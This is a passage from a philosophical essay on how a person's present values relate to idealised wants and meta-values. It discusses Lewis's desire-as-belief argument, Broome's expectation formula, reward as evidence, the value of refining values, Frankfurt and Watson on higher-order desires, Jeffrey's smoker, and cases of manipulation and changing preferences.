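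Stefánsson and Bradley (2016), in *Desire, Expectation and Invariance*, give another reason to reject invariance. It conflicts with Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, which Lewis was using. In that theory, the desirability of a proposition is usually understood as how welcome the news of its truth would be. Someone who is almost certain that they will survive the day would not be very excited to hear it. So as a good thing becomes more certain, its desirability falls towards the neutral point, which is the value of hearing something one already knew.

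They also argue against the two-level thesis without relying on Lewis's argument. Ann and Bob have fallen overboard and may drown. Their friend is 95% sure that it would be good if Ann were saved, and just as sure about Bob. Saving both seems about twice as desirable as saving one. But if desire equals credence, the friend would need a credence of about 1.9 that saving both would be good, and credences can't exceed 1. So we need degrees of goodness, which the expectation formula includes.

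### Does the expectation formula escape?

Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, had already proposed replacing belief with expectation. On this proposal, a rational person desires a thing to the degree that they expect goodness from it. If *G*ᵢ says that the world is good to degree *i*, then

*V*(*A*) = Σ *i* × *P*(*G*ᵢ|*A*),

where Σ means that we add up the terms for every degree *i*. Stefánsson and Bradley show that this follows from Jeffrey's own rule. The rule lets us divide the ways *A* could come true into groups and average the values of the groups, weighted by their probability given *A*. If we group worlds by how good they are, every world in group *i* has value *i*, and the rule becomes Broome's formula.

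The credences in Broome's formula are conditional on *A*. A similar formula uses unconditional credences about how good *A* would be, and Lewis also argued against it in 1988, again by assuming invariance. So whether his argument applies to *V*(*x*) = E[*U\**(*x*)] depends partly on which credences we use for the average.

Nora's calculation used a credence of 0.25 in hypothesis 1 for both options. Suppose choosing to live alone would be evidence that she is a solitary type, and would raise this credence to 0.4. Broome's formula then gives solitude a value of 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 2 = 5.2 instead of 4. Causal decision theorists would object that living alone wouldn't *make* her a solitary type, and would keep 0.25. Stefánsson and Bradley show that a causal version of Broome's formula also follows from their theory.

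The formula avoids the contradiction if it uses conditional credences. Learning *A* doesn't change any credence conditional on *A*, so if we measure value from a fixed zero, *V*(*A*) stays the same and even invariance holds. If we measure from Jeffrey's neutral point instead, *V*(*A*) does change, but the change may come only from the zero moving, with the ranking of worlds left as it was. Stefánsson and Bradley allow for the change by letting the content of "the world is good to degree *i*" shift as the agent learns, much as Hájek and Pettit suggested. Someone who wants a fixed target can keep *U\** fixed and let only the zero move.

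Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on ‘Desire as Belief’*, points out that Lewis did not try to refute a formula closely related to Broome's, on which the desire for *A* equals the credence, given *A*, that something objectively good happens. Lewis called this formula comparatively unproblematic, though it implies that all rational people ultimately desire the same good, which he, as a follower of Hume, would not have believed. The expectation formula does not imply this, because Nora's *U\** describes her own ideal self, and other people's ideal selves can differ from hers.

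The formula therefore survives Lewis's 1988 argument but may face others. In *A triviality result for the "desire by necessity" thesis*, Nissan-Rozen (2015) proves that Broome's thesis and three other reasonable conditions can hold together only in trivial cases. Anyone who relies on the formula has to give up at least one of those conditions.

### Reward as evidence

Few people have ever formed a credence about their ideal selves, so the formula may seem to attribute beliefs to them that they don't have. John Wentworth and David Lorell's account of how people learn about their values makes this less of a problem. It treats values as something people estimate, often without noticing, though it doesn't mention ideal selves.

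Wentworth and Lorell start from things people say about their own values. Someone might say that she thought she wanted a thing until she tried it, or that what she pursued for years was more a social script than a value of her own. These sound like beliefs about values that turned out to be false. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that the evidence for such beliefs is *reward*, by which they mean the brain's signals of pleasure, disgust and so on. In their account, a reward gives a person a reason to revise her view of what she values, as a wet pavement gives her a reason to think it has rained, but her rewards are not themselves her values.

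In their example, someone eats escamoles for the first time and enjoys the taste, so he comes to value them. He then hears that they are ant larvae, feels disgusted, and values them less. Next he hears that they are very healthy. He feels nothing, but he already values health, so he raises his estimate of their value. Finally, he realises that his built-in aversion to putting insects in his mouth would have made him feel disgusted whatever he valued. He therefore gives the disgust less weight and raises his estimate again, though he may still feel a bit sick.

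Statisticians call this last step *explaining away*. Suppose he thinks there is a 50% chance that he really disvalues eating larvae and an independent 50% chance that he has the built-in aversion. He also thinks that either would certainly cause disgust. When he feels disgusted, the probability that he disvalues eating larvae rises to two thirds. When he learns that he has the aversion, that probability falls back to one half, because the aversion alone would have caused the disgust.

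A similar step might deal with a sadist who enjoys hurting people but doesn't want to. If he is fairly sure that he was born with this reaction, his pleasure is weak evidence that he values other people's pain. Nora's probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 in the expectation formula had no stated basis, but she could use an account of what causes her enjoyment to judge how strongly it indicates what she values.

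Several readers objected that many of these changes are not discoveries about one's values. If I expect to love a dish and it disappoints me, I have learned about the dish. People also sometimes say that they used to care deeply about something and no longer do, which sounds like a real change in their values rather than the correction of a mistake.

The point about the dish is correct but compatible with the formula. *V*(*x*) depends both on what *x* is like and on what the ideal self would want, so learning about either can change it. The point about real changes is more serious. Wentworth and Lorell accept that values can change, and would infer a change if someone's rewards shifted over a long period. But if a person likes solitude more each year, she could be learning what she already values or her values could be changing, and her rewards might be the same in both cases.

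Another objection is that we can only learn *about* something if there is a fact for our beliefs to approach, and people's desires may not approach anything. Wentworth and Lorell reply that they claim only that people reason *as though* they had real values to discover. They compare such a person to a reasoner built to believe that it lives in a simple computer game, but which actually receives pictures from a webcam. It would keep trying to work out where the game's objects are, although there are none.

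That reply is reasonable for a theory of how people think, but it gives up the ideal wants that the expectation formula needs. Without them, Nora's estimates are not estimates of anything. One reader suggested a fact that such estimates could be about. Someone who has never eaten escamoles doesn't yet value them, but he may have a way of revising his values that would lead him to like them in almost any normal circumstances. This is close to a definition of an ideal want. But it concedes that he doesn't value escamoles yet, which will disappoint anyone who hoped to define his present values by his ideal wants.

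The hardest objection concerns errors. Wentworth and Lorell compare a person's values to an apple in a computer-generated video. The apple isn't real, but we can still learn about it and predict that a spot on it will reappear when it turns round again. If half of the screen suddenly goes blue, we conclude that the television is faulty. Similarly, if a person's rewards suddenly look strange, she can conclude that something has interfered with them and that her values haven't changed.

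But with no apple behind the picture, it is hard to see what makes this conclusion correct, since we could equally say that half the apple turned blue. Suppose someone loves singing but finds it meaningless while she is ill. The illness may be distorting her rewards, or she may value singing only when she is healthy. Both descriptions fit everything she has felt. People disagree in the same way about whether they would want to spend their lives in a machine that gave them wonderful experiences of an unreal world, and more data about their pleasures won't resolve the disagreement.

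Wentworth and Lorell answer that a quantity can be useful even if the data never fully determine it. In a standard statistical model of a gas, for example, someone who knew every particle's velocity would still be slightly uncertain of the temperature. If two people reach different conclusions from similar rewards, they must have started from different assumptions, which their brains somehow contain.

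For the gas, however, the remaining uncertainty is tiny, and almost any reasonable starting assumptions lead to nearly the same temperature. The two views of the machine are about as far apart as possible. On the tracking reading, one of them may still be closer to the truth about what is good. On the constitutive reading, something about the person has to determine which rewards count as errors, and her own standards for accepting changes are the obvious candidate.

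### Values as unfinished drafts

Some of these objections look less serious if present values are drafts. *Ah Motiva 2*, an essay on how values relate to new ideas, treats them roughly this way. In one example, someone who had used her voice for speaking concludes that God gave it to her so that she could sing. The conclusion draws on something she already had, but the essay describes the value of singing as new. More generally, a person can see some part of her mind as the beginning of a stronger pursuit, or a failed attempt at one, and then adopt that pursuit as a goal.

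The essay also gives a reason to doubt that people store anything like an estimate of each value. Caring about a friend consists partly of habits, such as noticing him in the street more readily than an acquaintance. If the friendship has faded, noticing him may revive it. It would be artificial to look in the person's head for a number representing the friendship's worth and ask whether it was accurate.

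We can still describe the draft view formally. Let *V*₀ be a person's present values and *V*₁, *V*₂ and so on her values after further rounds of reflection. If these approach a limit, we can call the limit her ideal wants, and *V*₀ approximates them if it is close to the limit. *V*₀ need not equal the *expected* limit. Suppose Nora is about to start cello lessons and knows that people who do usually come to care a great deal about music. She can expect to care much more in five years without caring that much today. This predictable rise is normal if her present values are a draft, but it would be a mistake if they were an estimate, since she should already have raised it.

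Nora may practise reluctantly, skip concerts and feel nothing when she hears a cello, even though E[*U\**(music)] is high. A defender of the formula could say that this high expectation means she already values music highly, but it seems more accurate to say that she believes she will value it, or perhaps that she ought to. Her belief about her ideal wants therefore differs from her present value, even if both are reasonable.

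The draft view also has problems. If reflection could end in several places, there may be no single endpoint for Nora's present values to approximate. Even if there is one, a first draft may have almost nothing in common with the finished novel, and the novel doesn't determine what was in the first draft. If Nora's values are drafts, her ideal wants may describe what those values will become, but we would still have to look at Nora as she is now to find out what she values.

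### What refining one's values is worth

Reflection can correct an estimate or create a new value. It can also make a value more specific when the value is too vague to guide a choice. In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) model this process and prove that, under certain conditions, a person should expect to benefit from it. They wanted a result for values similar to the statistician I. J. Good's 1967 proof that free information about the world cannot lower expected utility.

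They use a form of decision theory that Jeffrey developed with Ethan Bolker. It treats acts, like everything else a person can value, as propositions, and any proposition can be divided into more specific ones. To *refine* an act is to divide it this way and judge each version separately. For example, Nora might divide living with other people into living with her family and living with friends.

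The theorem has two main assumptions. The first is the *Refinement Reflection Principle*. If *U*₀(*A*) is the value a person now gives an act and *U*₁(*A*) is the value she will give it after refining it, then

*U*₀(*A*) = E[*U*₁(*A*)].

Nora's estimates met this condition when her expected later value for solitude was 4. The second assumption, *refinement uncertainty*, is that the person is unsure what she will find and that there is no chance of the two versions turning out exactly equal. The theorem also requires that refining is free and that the act she refines is currently one of her best. Under these assumptions, the expected value of her best option after refinement is strictly greater than the value of her best option before.

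Let *u*₁ and *u*₂ be the values she will give to the two versions, and *p* the probability that the act, if she chose it without refining it, would turn out to be the first. Choosing the unrefined act is worth the weighted average, *pu*₁ + (1 − *p*)*u*₂. After refining the act, she can choose whichever version is better. The larger of two different numbers is greater than an average that gives weight to both, so she expects to gain by refining the act.

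Company is worth 7 to Nora. Suppose that if she chose company without reflecting, she would be equally likely to end up with family or friends. She thinks that if she reflected, she would be equally likely to find that family is worth 9 and friends 5, or the reverse. The average is 7 either way, but after reflecting she can choose the option worth 9, so she expects to gain 2. The theorem uses continuous ranges of possible values, but the reason for the gain is the same. Her month alone had no expected benefit, because neither result would have led her to a better choice.

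Reflection takes time. London and Mohseni show that if each round brings a fixed loss and the expected gains shrink towards zero, a person should go on as long as the next round's expected gain is greater than that loss. If even the first round's expected gain is too small, she should act on the values she has.

Refinement can sometimes also avoid the need for a common scale. Someone torn between honesty and compassion may not know how to weigh them, but if she looks more closely at her options, she might find one that is better by both standards. Similarly, Nora might find that having her own flat in a shared house would be best on both hypotheses about her ideal wants, and she could then choose it without knowing how their scales compare. London and Mohseni prove that refinement has some chance of resolving a dilemma like this, but they have to assume that such an option is possible.

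It is less clear that the theorem is about learning one's *values*. In the paper's main illustration, an arborist and a baker both claim a rare orange and think that any gain for one is a loss for the other. They realise that the arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker mainly wants the rind, so both can get what they want. One could say that the arborist always wanted to grow more trees and has only noticed which part of the orange he needs. On this reading, he has found a better way to serve a value he already had, as Fred would if he learned which box held the diamond.

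London and Mohseni reply that learning about values can't be just a kind of factual learning, because its benefits extend to conflicts between people, where factual information can do harm. They prove that when one player in a simple zero-sum game refines an act, both players can expect to gain in the best resulting equilibrium. But the proof assumes that refinement changes the two players' payoffs independently, which almost always stops the game from being zero-sum. They note that this assumption fails for chess and poker, whose rules keep the game zero-sum however finely the players divide their moves.

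Using the theorem to show that reflection is worthwhile has a more basic problem. The Refinement Reflection Principle only requires that a person's *average* later valuation match her present one, and a random disturbance can meet that condition too. Suppose a machine would toss a coin and make Nora rate family at 9 and friends at 5, or the reverse. Her average for company would still be 7, and afterwards she would choose whichever she rated at 9. By the theorem's measure she would expect to gain 2, just as she would by reflecting, but today she has no reason to want the machine to set her preferences.

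To count the 9 as a real gain, Nora must also trust the process that produced it. She must think that if reflection led her to value living with her family at 9, that would be a good reason to value it at 9 now. Most of us would trust a long conversation with a wise friend but not the machine, even if both produced the same numbers.

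## Meta-values: rules for which changes of value to accept

Nora would let a wise friend change what she wants but wouldn't let a coin-tossing machine do it, so she already has at least one meta-value, a standard for which changes to her values to accept.

### What an update rule does

An *update rule* takes a person's present values and a new experience or argument and returns revised values. Let *V*₀ stand for the present values, *e* for the experience and *F* for the rule. The revised values are

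*V*₁ = *F*(*V*₀, *e*).

Some update rules only describe how values change. Such a rule might predict exactly what flattery would do to Nora without implying that flattery improves her. To say which changes she should accept, we can add a test, *T*, that takes *V*₀, *e* and *V*₁ and returns either "accept" or "reject". If the result is "accept", Nora moves to *V*₁, and otherwise she keeps *V*₀. The test has to include *e* because Nora might accept a new love of company if it came from living with friends but not if it came from the machine.

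A meta-value can be a test of this kind, or simply a want about wants. *Preference over preferences* mentions people who wish they preferred exercise to overeating, or altruism to selfishness. Such a wish describes the preferences someone wants to end up with, but may not specify how to acquire them. A woman who wishes she liked exercise might gladly let a hypnotist make her like it. She might also apply a test by refusing to let any hypnotist influence her political opinions, whatever they are.

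A meta-value can also be a rule for settling conflicts. In an example from Strohmaier and Messerli's *Preference Change*, Lane prefers David Bowie to Britney Spears and Spears to the Bee Gees. If she came to prefer the Bee Gees to Bowie and changed nothing else, her preferences would be circular. She could fix this by moving Spears below the Bee Gees or above Bowie. A ban on circular preferences requires a change but doesn't specify which, so she needs another rule, perhaps to keep whichever preference is stronger. Strohmaier and Messerli add that such a ban can start a change as well as limit one. A reader who notices that he prefers Melville to Shakespeare and Shakespeare to Goethe may come to prefer Melville to Goethe for that reason.

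It isn't always clear whether someone has a meta-value. Steiner, in *Meta-Preferences Are Weird*, lists three things we could mean by saying that a smoker has a meta-preference against smoking. He might be willing to take a pill that made him stop. He might have the feelings and ways of talking that go with wanting to quit. Or, if someone were training a very powerful AI, he might try to change its code so that it didn't treat smoking as one of his real preferences. Steiner thinks these share a pattern but no essence. A smoker can fit one of these descriptions and not another. He might complain about his habit every morning and still refuse the pill. We would then have to decide what his meta-value is before we could use it to work out his ideal wants.

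### Wanting to want

The best-known account of wants about wants is Harry Frankfurt's essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971, reprinted in Watson's 1982 anthology *Free Will*). A *first-order desire* is a desire to do something, such as take a drug, and a *second-order desire* is a desire to have or not have a certain first-order desire. Frankfurt describes a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel a craving for the drug to understand them better. The doctor doesn't want to take the drug, so he hopes the craving won't affect what he does. When someone does want a particular desire to move them to act, Frankfurt calls this a *second-order volition*.

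Frankfurt illustrates the idea with three addicts who have the same irresistible craving. The unwilling addict also wants to abstain, and he wants to act on that desire. He never does, but because he identifies with it, he can sensibly say that the force that makes him take the drug is not his own. The willing addict is delighted with his addiction and would try to revive the craving if it faded. The *wanton* addict may have the same conflicting desires as the unwilling one and may plan cleverly how to get the drug, but he doesn't care which desire he acts on.

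Frankfurt used these cases to discuss free will, but they also suit a theory of present values. All these addicts take the drug, but we can still say that the willing addict values taking it and the unwilling one doesn't. The wanton has no view about his own desires, so an idealisation can't draw on one. We could give him more information, but he would have no answer if we asked which of his desires he would like to keep.

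Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, objected that a second-order volition is only another desire. Adding it to a conflict adds one more competing desire, without explaining why it should count for more than the others. The addict might not care whether his second-order volition wins, in which case he is a wanton with respect to his second-order desires. A third-order desire would have the same problem.

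Frankfurt saw that the series of higher-order desires could go on forever, and joked that only "common sense and, perhaps, a saving fatigue" stops people from extending it. He thought someone could also end it by committing himself decisively to one of his first-order desires, since this settles which desire to side with. Watson replied that this is arbitrary if it only means refusing to go any higher. If the commitment itself is what matters, the orders of desire are unnecessary, because people can commit themselves directly to a course of action.

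Watson seems right that a desire doesn't gain authority just by being about another desire. *Stanovich on CEV* quotes a passage that suggests using a third-order judgement to settle conflicts between lower-order preferences. For example, John smokes and prefers smoking, but he would prefer to prefer not to smoke. When he compares these two preferences, he sides with the second-order one. Two levels now oppose one, but it would be odd to settle the conflict by counting levels. If John worked out a fourth-order preference in favour of smoking, that would hardly change what he values.

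Watson's own account separates valuing from wanting. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet, but see nothing to be said for doing it. For Watson, a person's values are roughly the aims and principles they would describe, in a cool and honest moment, as part of a good and defensible life. Value judgements are usually about what to do, not about desires. A smoker first concludes that she should quit, so she wants her desire to quit to override her desire to smoke. This second-order volition then gets all its authority from her judgement that she should quit.

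The economist Amartya Sen had a different reason to look beyond a single set of preferences. In *Rational Fools* (1977), quoted in *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006), he complains that economists expect one preference ordering to represent a person's interests and welfare, summarise that person's idea of what should be done, and describe their actual choices. Someone with no use for these distinctions, he says, "must be a bit of a fool". Sen suggested that we also consider rankings of preference orderings.

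Suppose a woman is choosing between steak, fish and lentils. She enjoys them in that order, thinks it right to eat them in the reverse order, and usually chooses fish first, then steak, then lentils. Three dishes can be ranked in six ways, and she can rank these six rankings by how much she would like each to be her own. She might put the one she thinks right at the top, her present habits in the middle and her tastes at the bottom. This gives her more guidance than a single wish to prefer lentils, because she can also see which other changes would be improvements. But it gives her no reason to let the ranking of rankings govern the rest, and she could just as well have one that puts her tastes at the top.

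Economists usually infer preferences from choices, which is harder when a person has several preference orderings. The woman's choice of fish at the dinner, for example, could be a compromise between pleasure and principle, but someone who likes fish best would make the same choice. Silva-Leander (2024), in *Revealed Meta-Preferences*, looks for versions of the standard assumption behind such inferences that are consistent with Sen's criticism.

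### Jeffrey's smoker

Richard Jeffrey showed in a 1974 article (later revised for the second edition of *The Logic of Decision*) how someone can prefer smoking and also prefer not to have that preference, without contradicting herself. He includes a person's preferences in the description of each outcome, so we can ask both how good it would be for her to smoke and how good it would be for her to prefer smoking.

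| Outcome | Probability | Desirability |
|---|---|---|
| She smokes and prefers smoking | 0.80 | 4 |
| She abstains but prefers smoking | 0.15 | 1 |
| She smokes but prefers abstaining | 0.01 | 0 |
| She abstains and prefers abstaining | 0.04 | 10 |

We can now apply Jeffrey's averaging rule. She smokes in two of the outcomes, whose probabilities add up to 0.81, and abstains in the other two, whose probabilities add up to 0.19. So

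smoking: (0.80 × 4 + 0.01 × 0) / 0.81 ≈ 3.95

abstaining: (0.15 × 1 + 0.04 × 10) / 0.19 ≈ 2.89.

She therefore prefers smoking. We can group the same outcomes by what she prefers:

preferring to smoke: (0.80 × 4 + 0.15 × 1) / 0.95 ≈ 3.53

preferring to abstain: (0.01 × 0 + 0.04 × 10) / 0.05 = 8.

So she would much prefer to be someone who prefers abstaining. Abstaining looks bad to her because, if she abstained, there is a 15 in 19 chance that she would spend her days longing for a cigarette. If she preferred abstaining, she would have a 4 in 5 chance of the best outcome, in which she abstains and is happy about it.

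Her meta-preference also depends on whether she would act on the new preference. If we swap the last two probabilities, so that she would usually go on smoking against her will, preferring to abstain is worth only (0.04 × 0 + 0.01 × 10) / 0.05 = 2. By her own standards, she would then be better off as a contented smoker.

In this model, both preferences come from the same four desirabilities, so things she already cares about support her wish to change. No higher-order desire overrules a lower one. This partly answers Watson, because her meta-preference is more than just another competing desire.

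But the model doesn't distinguish between very different reasons for wanting to want something. A tennis player might get promoted if she liked golf, because her boss plays it. She could then prefer to prefer golf in exactly Jeffrey's sense, but her love of tennis isn't alien to her in the way the unwilling addict's craving is to him, and it would be wrong to say she really values golf. An idealisation that gave people every preference that would be useful to them would therefore misrepresent what they value now.

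### Insight or manipulation

In the introduction to *Free Will*, Watson points out that Frankfurt's theory doesn't explain what is wrong with brainwashing. Citizens of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, whose rulers condition them from birth, might have exactly the desires they want to have. Watson adds in a note that his own theory has the same problem, since someone else could have designed the citizens' values and desires to agree perfectly.

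Two cases from the debate about idealisation make the problem more precise. In the first, a novel contains no falsehoods or errors of logic, but it regularly turns its readers into egoists. Clara, who thinks of herself as an altruist, learns that it would convert her too. In the second, a machine gives people such bliss that they come to regard time in it as the highest good. It works through the same reward signals in the brain as travel, good food and love, but the signals are stronger. Clara currently cares more about other things than about pleasure, but would change her mind if she tried the machine. A fully informed Clara would presumably know what is in the novel and what the bliss is like, so we need to know whether these changes would bring her closer to her ideal wants.

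An obvious rule is to accept changes that come from true information and reject those that come from falsehoods. This would reject the change in Clara if a liar turned her against charities by inventing scandals, but it accepts the changes caused by the novel and the machine. A stricter rule could require a full and balanced picture. It would reject the novel's effect if the novel dwelt on ungrateful beggars and left out everyone whom kindness had helped, and the machine's effect if its users could no longer remember what friendship was like. But if the novel is fair to altruists and the machine's users remember friendship well, the stricter rule accepts both changes too.

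Another rule is to accept a change of value only if the persuasion depended on its content. If an orator could have convinced Clara just as easily of the opposite, her agreement has little to do with what he said. The novel passes this test if its effect depends on its particular story, so that a version with an altruistic moral would not persuade readers. The machine is harder to classify. If the engineers attached the same signals to counting blades of grass, its users would probably come to value counting grass, which suggests that the content doesn't matter. But if the bliss itself is the content, it matters a great deal, since a machine that produced boredom would convert nobody.

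This rule rejects some changes that seem healthy. For example, most people who love their home town would have loved a different one if they had grown up there. The rule also accepts some changes that seem bad, because a message might corrupt people through what it says. The usual reason for the rule is that a method which can persuade people of anything is a poor guide to the truth, but that reason applies only on the tracking reading.

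A constitutive theorist could argue instead that persuasion that works regardless of its content ignores what Clara cares about, so its results tell us little about her. This seems more promising, and it suggests asking whether the novel persuades her by appealing to values she already has. It might show her how badly she has neglected her own health and friendships, which have always mattered to her. We could then accept at least part of the change. If nothing she cared about beforehand favours egoism, the novel looks more like a drug.

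Changes that don't last are easier to deal with. Watson notes that a desire, while it is present, can make someone think its object worth pursuing, though he thought otherwise before and will again afterwards. If Clara no longer ranked the machine above everything else a week after leaving it, we could treat her earlier opinion like one formed while drunk. But if a change lasts, waiting won't show us whether it came from insight or damage.

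We could also tell Clara exactly how the influence works and see whether the change survives. Someone may lose interest in a watch once she realises that she wants it only because an advertisement showed it on a film star. Love of a home town usually survives this test, which is an advantage over the rule about content. But Clara might understand how the novel converted her and still be grateful, since manipulators can make people approve of the manipulation.

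Perhaps, then, we should use the standards Clara had before she opened the book. As with the Muggletonians, this can make it too easy for her to reject anything she dislikes. One way to check is to ask whether she would welcome an equally gripping novel that regularly turned egoists into altruists by the same methods. If she would, and can point to no other difference between the two cases, she is defending her altruism rather than applying a standard for how people should change their minds. She is entitled to defend it, since it is one of her values, but it would be misleading to say that the original novel had broken her rules.

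### Judging a change from before or after

Clara would reject egoism before reading the novel and approve of it afterwards. *The Desire Machine*, a paper about what is good for people whose desires change, argues that judging by either the earlier or the later desires leads to trouble. Its "machine" is brain surgery that makes people want whatever happens. They then have no frustrated desires, but they sink into lethargy because they have no motive to do anything.

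Judging a change of desire by the desires held before it seems too conservative. If Clara stopped wanting to help strangers, she would help fewer of them, so her present desire to help them counts against losing it. The paper argues that the same reasoning would rule out almost any change of desire, and that by this standard we should never have given up our childhood desires.

This seems exaggerated. A child who wants to be an astronaut may also want to grow up, and may want to go into space only if she would enjoy it then. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* (Bykvist 2007) describes such desires as conditional on their own persistence. Many people want to be married only if they would still want it once they were. Others have religious ideals about marriage that don't depend on how they will feel later, and someone who wants to be honest next year usually wants this even if she will have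 stopped caring about honesty by then. Earlier desires therefore weigh much more against losing ideals than against losing tastes, which is roughly the right result for a theory of present values.

A more serious problem with judging by later desires is that it favours desires that are easy to satisfy. Suppose someone could acquire either a desire to go to Mars or a desire to take up woodworking. He would prefer whichever desire he acquired, but he is far more likely to satisfy the desire for woodworking, so it looks like the better one to acquire. By the same reasoning, the best desires are those that the world already satisfies, and the surgery provides only those.

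One reply is to require that new desires fit together with old ones. The surgery fails this requirement because it changes desires much too abruptly to extend them coherently. *The Desire Machine* objects that an adult's desires aren't a coherent extension of those she had at five either, and that Stalin's desire to send his enemies to Siberia fitted very well with his other desires. These are good objections to coherence as an account of what is good for people, but weaker objections to a theory of what people value now. A five-year-old plausibly doesn't yet value most of what she will care about at forty, and Stalin probably did value getting rid of his enemies.

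The paper's own view is that desires can be *fitting*, as fear is fitting when its object is dangerous. A desire is fitting if its object is desirable, and satisfying a more fitting desire benefits someone more. Suppose the surgery would leave a man with a hundred satisfied desires with an average fittingness of 0.1, while an ordinary life would give him twenty with an average of 0.8. If the desires are equally strong, the surgery scores 10 and the ordinary life 16. This gives a good reason to avoid the surgery, but the paper notes that this account departs from pure subjectivism. What is desirable may differ between creatures, as dog food is desirable for a dog but not for its owner, but it doesn't depend only on what anyone actually desires. A constitutive theorist can't use this reply without giving up much of their own view.

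Bykvist shows that agreement between the earlier and later selves doesn't always help. In one of his examples, which we can apply to marriage, a woman has the following attitudes to her two possible lives. Positive numbers mean that she favours a life, negative numbers that she disfavours it, and 0 that she is indifferent.

| | Single life | Married life |
|---|---|---|
| Her attitude if she stays single | 0 | −2 |
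| Her attitude if she marries | 8 | 6 |

She prefers the single life whatever she does, so it seems to be better for her. But if she stays single she will be indifferent to her life, and if she marries she will like it. Another natural principle is that a life is good for someone if and only if she would favour it while living it. By that principle the married life is good for her and the single life isn't, so the single life can't be better, which contradicts the first conclusion.

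Idealisation doesn't remove the contradiction. If she knew how she would feel in each life, her two possible selves might agree, but only where their desires were conditional on their own persistence. Ideals can still conflict under full information. Defining her ideal selves as caring only about what is objectively desirable would make their desires redundant, as Bykvist points out, because the objective standard would already have settled the question.

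Bykvist's solution is to let each possible self judge only the life she would be living. We compare the two values on the table's diagonal, 0 for the single life and 6 for the married one, and conclude that marriage is better for her. She would prefer the single life either way, but that no longer settles the matter. This comparison doesn't require a common scale, because favouring a life is better than being indifferent to it.

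The rule avoids the contradiction but handles the surgery badly. Patients are delighted with their lives after the surgery, so someone who would only moderately like her ordinary life should apparently have it. Bykvist assumes that we have already removed desires that aren't rational, autonomous or authentic, which might exclude the patients' desires. But deciding whether a desire is autonomous would require a way of telling insight from manipulation, which Clara lacked.

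Bykvist's question is also about which life would be better for the woman. If she is still single and asks what she values now, she can't rely on her married self's attitudes for the answer unless her present outlook gives them some authority. She might trust the judgement of someone who has been married, or she might expect marriage to lower her standards.

### Why a meta-value should overrule a want

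A person's standards for changing her mind and her cravings are both attitudes of hers, so a theory that gives the standards priority has to explain why. The explanation can't be that the standards are higher-order attitudes. Suppose Martin grew up in a church that taught him that homosexuality was wrong, and he is attracted to men but wants not to be. Frankfurt's theory seems to identify Martin with his second-order desire, but many of us would say that his upbringing gave him that desire and that the attraction is what is really his.

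Martin's second-order desire may rest on a false belief and might disappear if he were better informed. In that case, we would be choosing between his desires by what he would want if better informed, not by their order. And if he stopped believing what his church taught but still felt ashamed, we would have even less reason to side with the shame. Watson describes a similar case, in which someone taught to avoid divorce at all costs still feels an aversion to it, though he sees no justification for staying married. Watson denies that this aversion is one of the person's values.

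A better explanation is that a meta-value often represents many other things a person cares about. Jeffrey's smoker would like to lose her preference for smoking because she doesn't have it in the outcome she likes best. In real life she might want to stay healthy, save money and see her children grow up. Her meta-value then outweighs the craving for much the same reason that several strong desires outweigh one. This also explains why Martin's case is different, since his wish to be heterosexual might serve nothing else he cares about once he had given up the belief behind it.

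Meta-values also concern how a person's values should change, which most wants do not. A smoker's craving for a cigarette is a desire to smoke, not a view about whether cravings should shape who she becomes. If she has a standard for that, and nothing else in her outlook bears on it, it is natural to use the standard. The standard then has authority over how her values should change, but not over everything she does in the meantime. For example, someone who hopes to become less fond of sweets may still reasonably enjoy the cake she is eating.

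Watson suggests a further reason, which is that people can reject any of their values only by relying on other values. Someone who tried to reject all of them at once would have no point of view left. Clara therefore has to assess the novel by some of her present standards, even if she later decides that they were poor ones. This shows that some standards must have authority for her, though not that any particular standard must.

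Even given these reasons, ordinary wants can correct a meta-value. Suppose a man believes that his concerns should be impartial, then realises that this means caring no more about his daughter than about a stranger's child. He could give up his special love for her, or he could conclude that his principle is flawed. Most people would probably question the principle, and it would be strange to call this a failure of reflection. An update rule that always gave meta-values priority would misrepresent how such people think. But if ordinary wants can lead people to revise the standards they use to judge those wants, the revisions may never end.

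If meta-values get their authority in these ways, it also becomes harder to define present values by ideal wants. To find Clara's ideal wants, we need to know which changes her meta-values would allow, but those meta-values are among the present values we are trying to define. We could avoid this circle by taking her meta-values as she actually has them and using ideal wants to define only her other values. That would work, but we would have to concede that a person can value something, such as honesty in how others persuade her, without our asking what she would want after ideal reflection. It would then be fair to ask why her love of music or of her friends needs a different explanation.

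## Whether every mental state becomes a modified want

Suppose a defender of the proposal insists that Clara values music today because she would want it in her life after ideal reflection. That reflection would draw on more than her love of music. Her beliefs, her moods and her memories would all affect where it ended. If a state counts as a value because reflection would lead from it to an ideal want, a great deal of her mind may turn out to consist of wants. The worry has four steps:

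1. A present state is one of a person's values if ideal reflection would turn it into an ideal want.
2. Reflection works through beliefs, sensations, moods, memories and habits as well as desires.
3. For almost any state, some route of reflection leads from it to an ideal want.
4. So almost any state is a want in modified form.

A *modified want* is a state that counts as a want only because idealisation would turn it into one.

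Six cases help test the argument. Bernard Williams, in *Internal and external reasons* (1981), describes a man who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes the petrol in front of him for gin. Warren Quinn imagined in 1993 that he was in a strange state that made him turn on any radio he saw was off, though not in order to hear anything. Smithies and Weiss, in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, add that this "radioman" acts intentionally. He will go into a room if he believes there are radios inside, but not if he believes they would explode. The third case is a dream, taken from Flint's question about wants and dreams. The other cases are an itch, a grudge and a low mood.

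| Present state | What happens on reflection | Resulting ideal want |
|---|---|---|
| An itchy insect bite | He learns that scratching causes infections | To leave the bite alone |
| A grudge against a sister who missed her wedding | She learns why her sister stayed away | To make peace |
| A low mood that has lasted for weeks | He asks what is wrong and decides it is his job | To change jobs |
| The belief that a glass of petrol is gin | He learns what is in the glass | To pour it away |
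| A dream about a beach | She remembers how happy she was there as a child | To live near the sea |
| A disposition to turn on radios | He notices that he does it for no reason | To be rid of the disposition |

None of these routes is far-fetched, but the conclusion would imply that the belief that the glass holds gin is a modified want to pour petrol away, and that the disposition to turn on radios is a modified want to stop turning them on.

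### What we would lose

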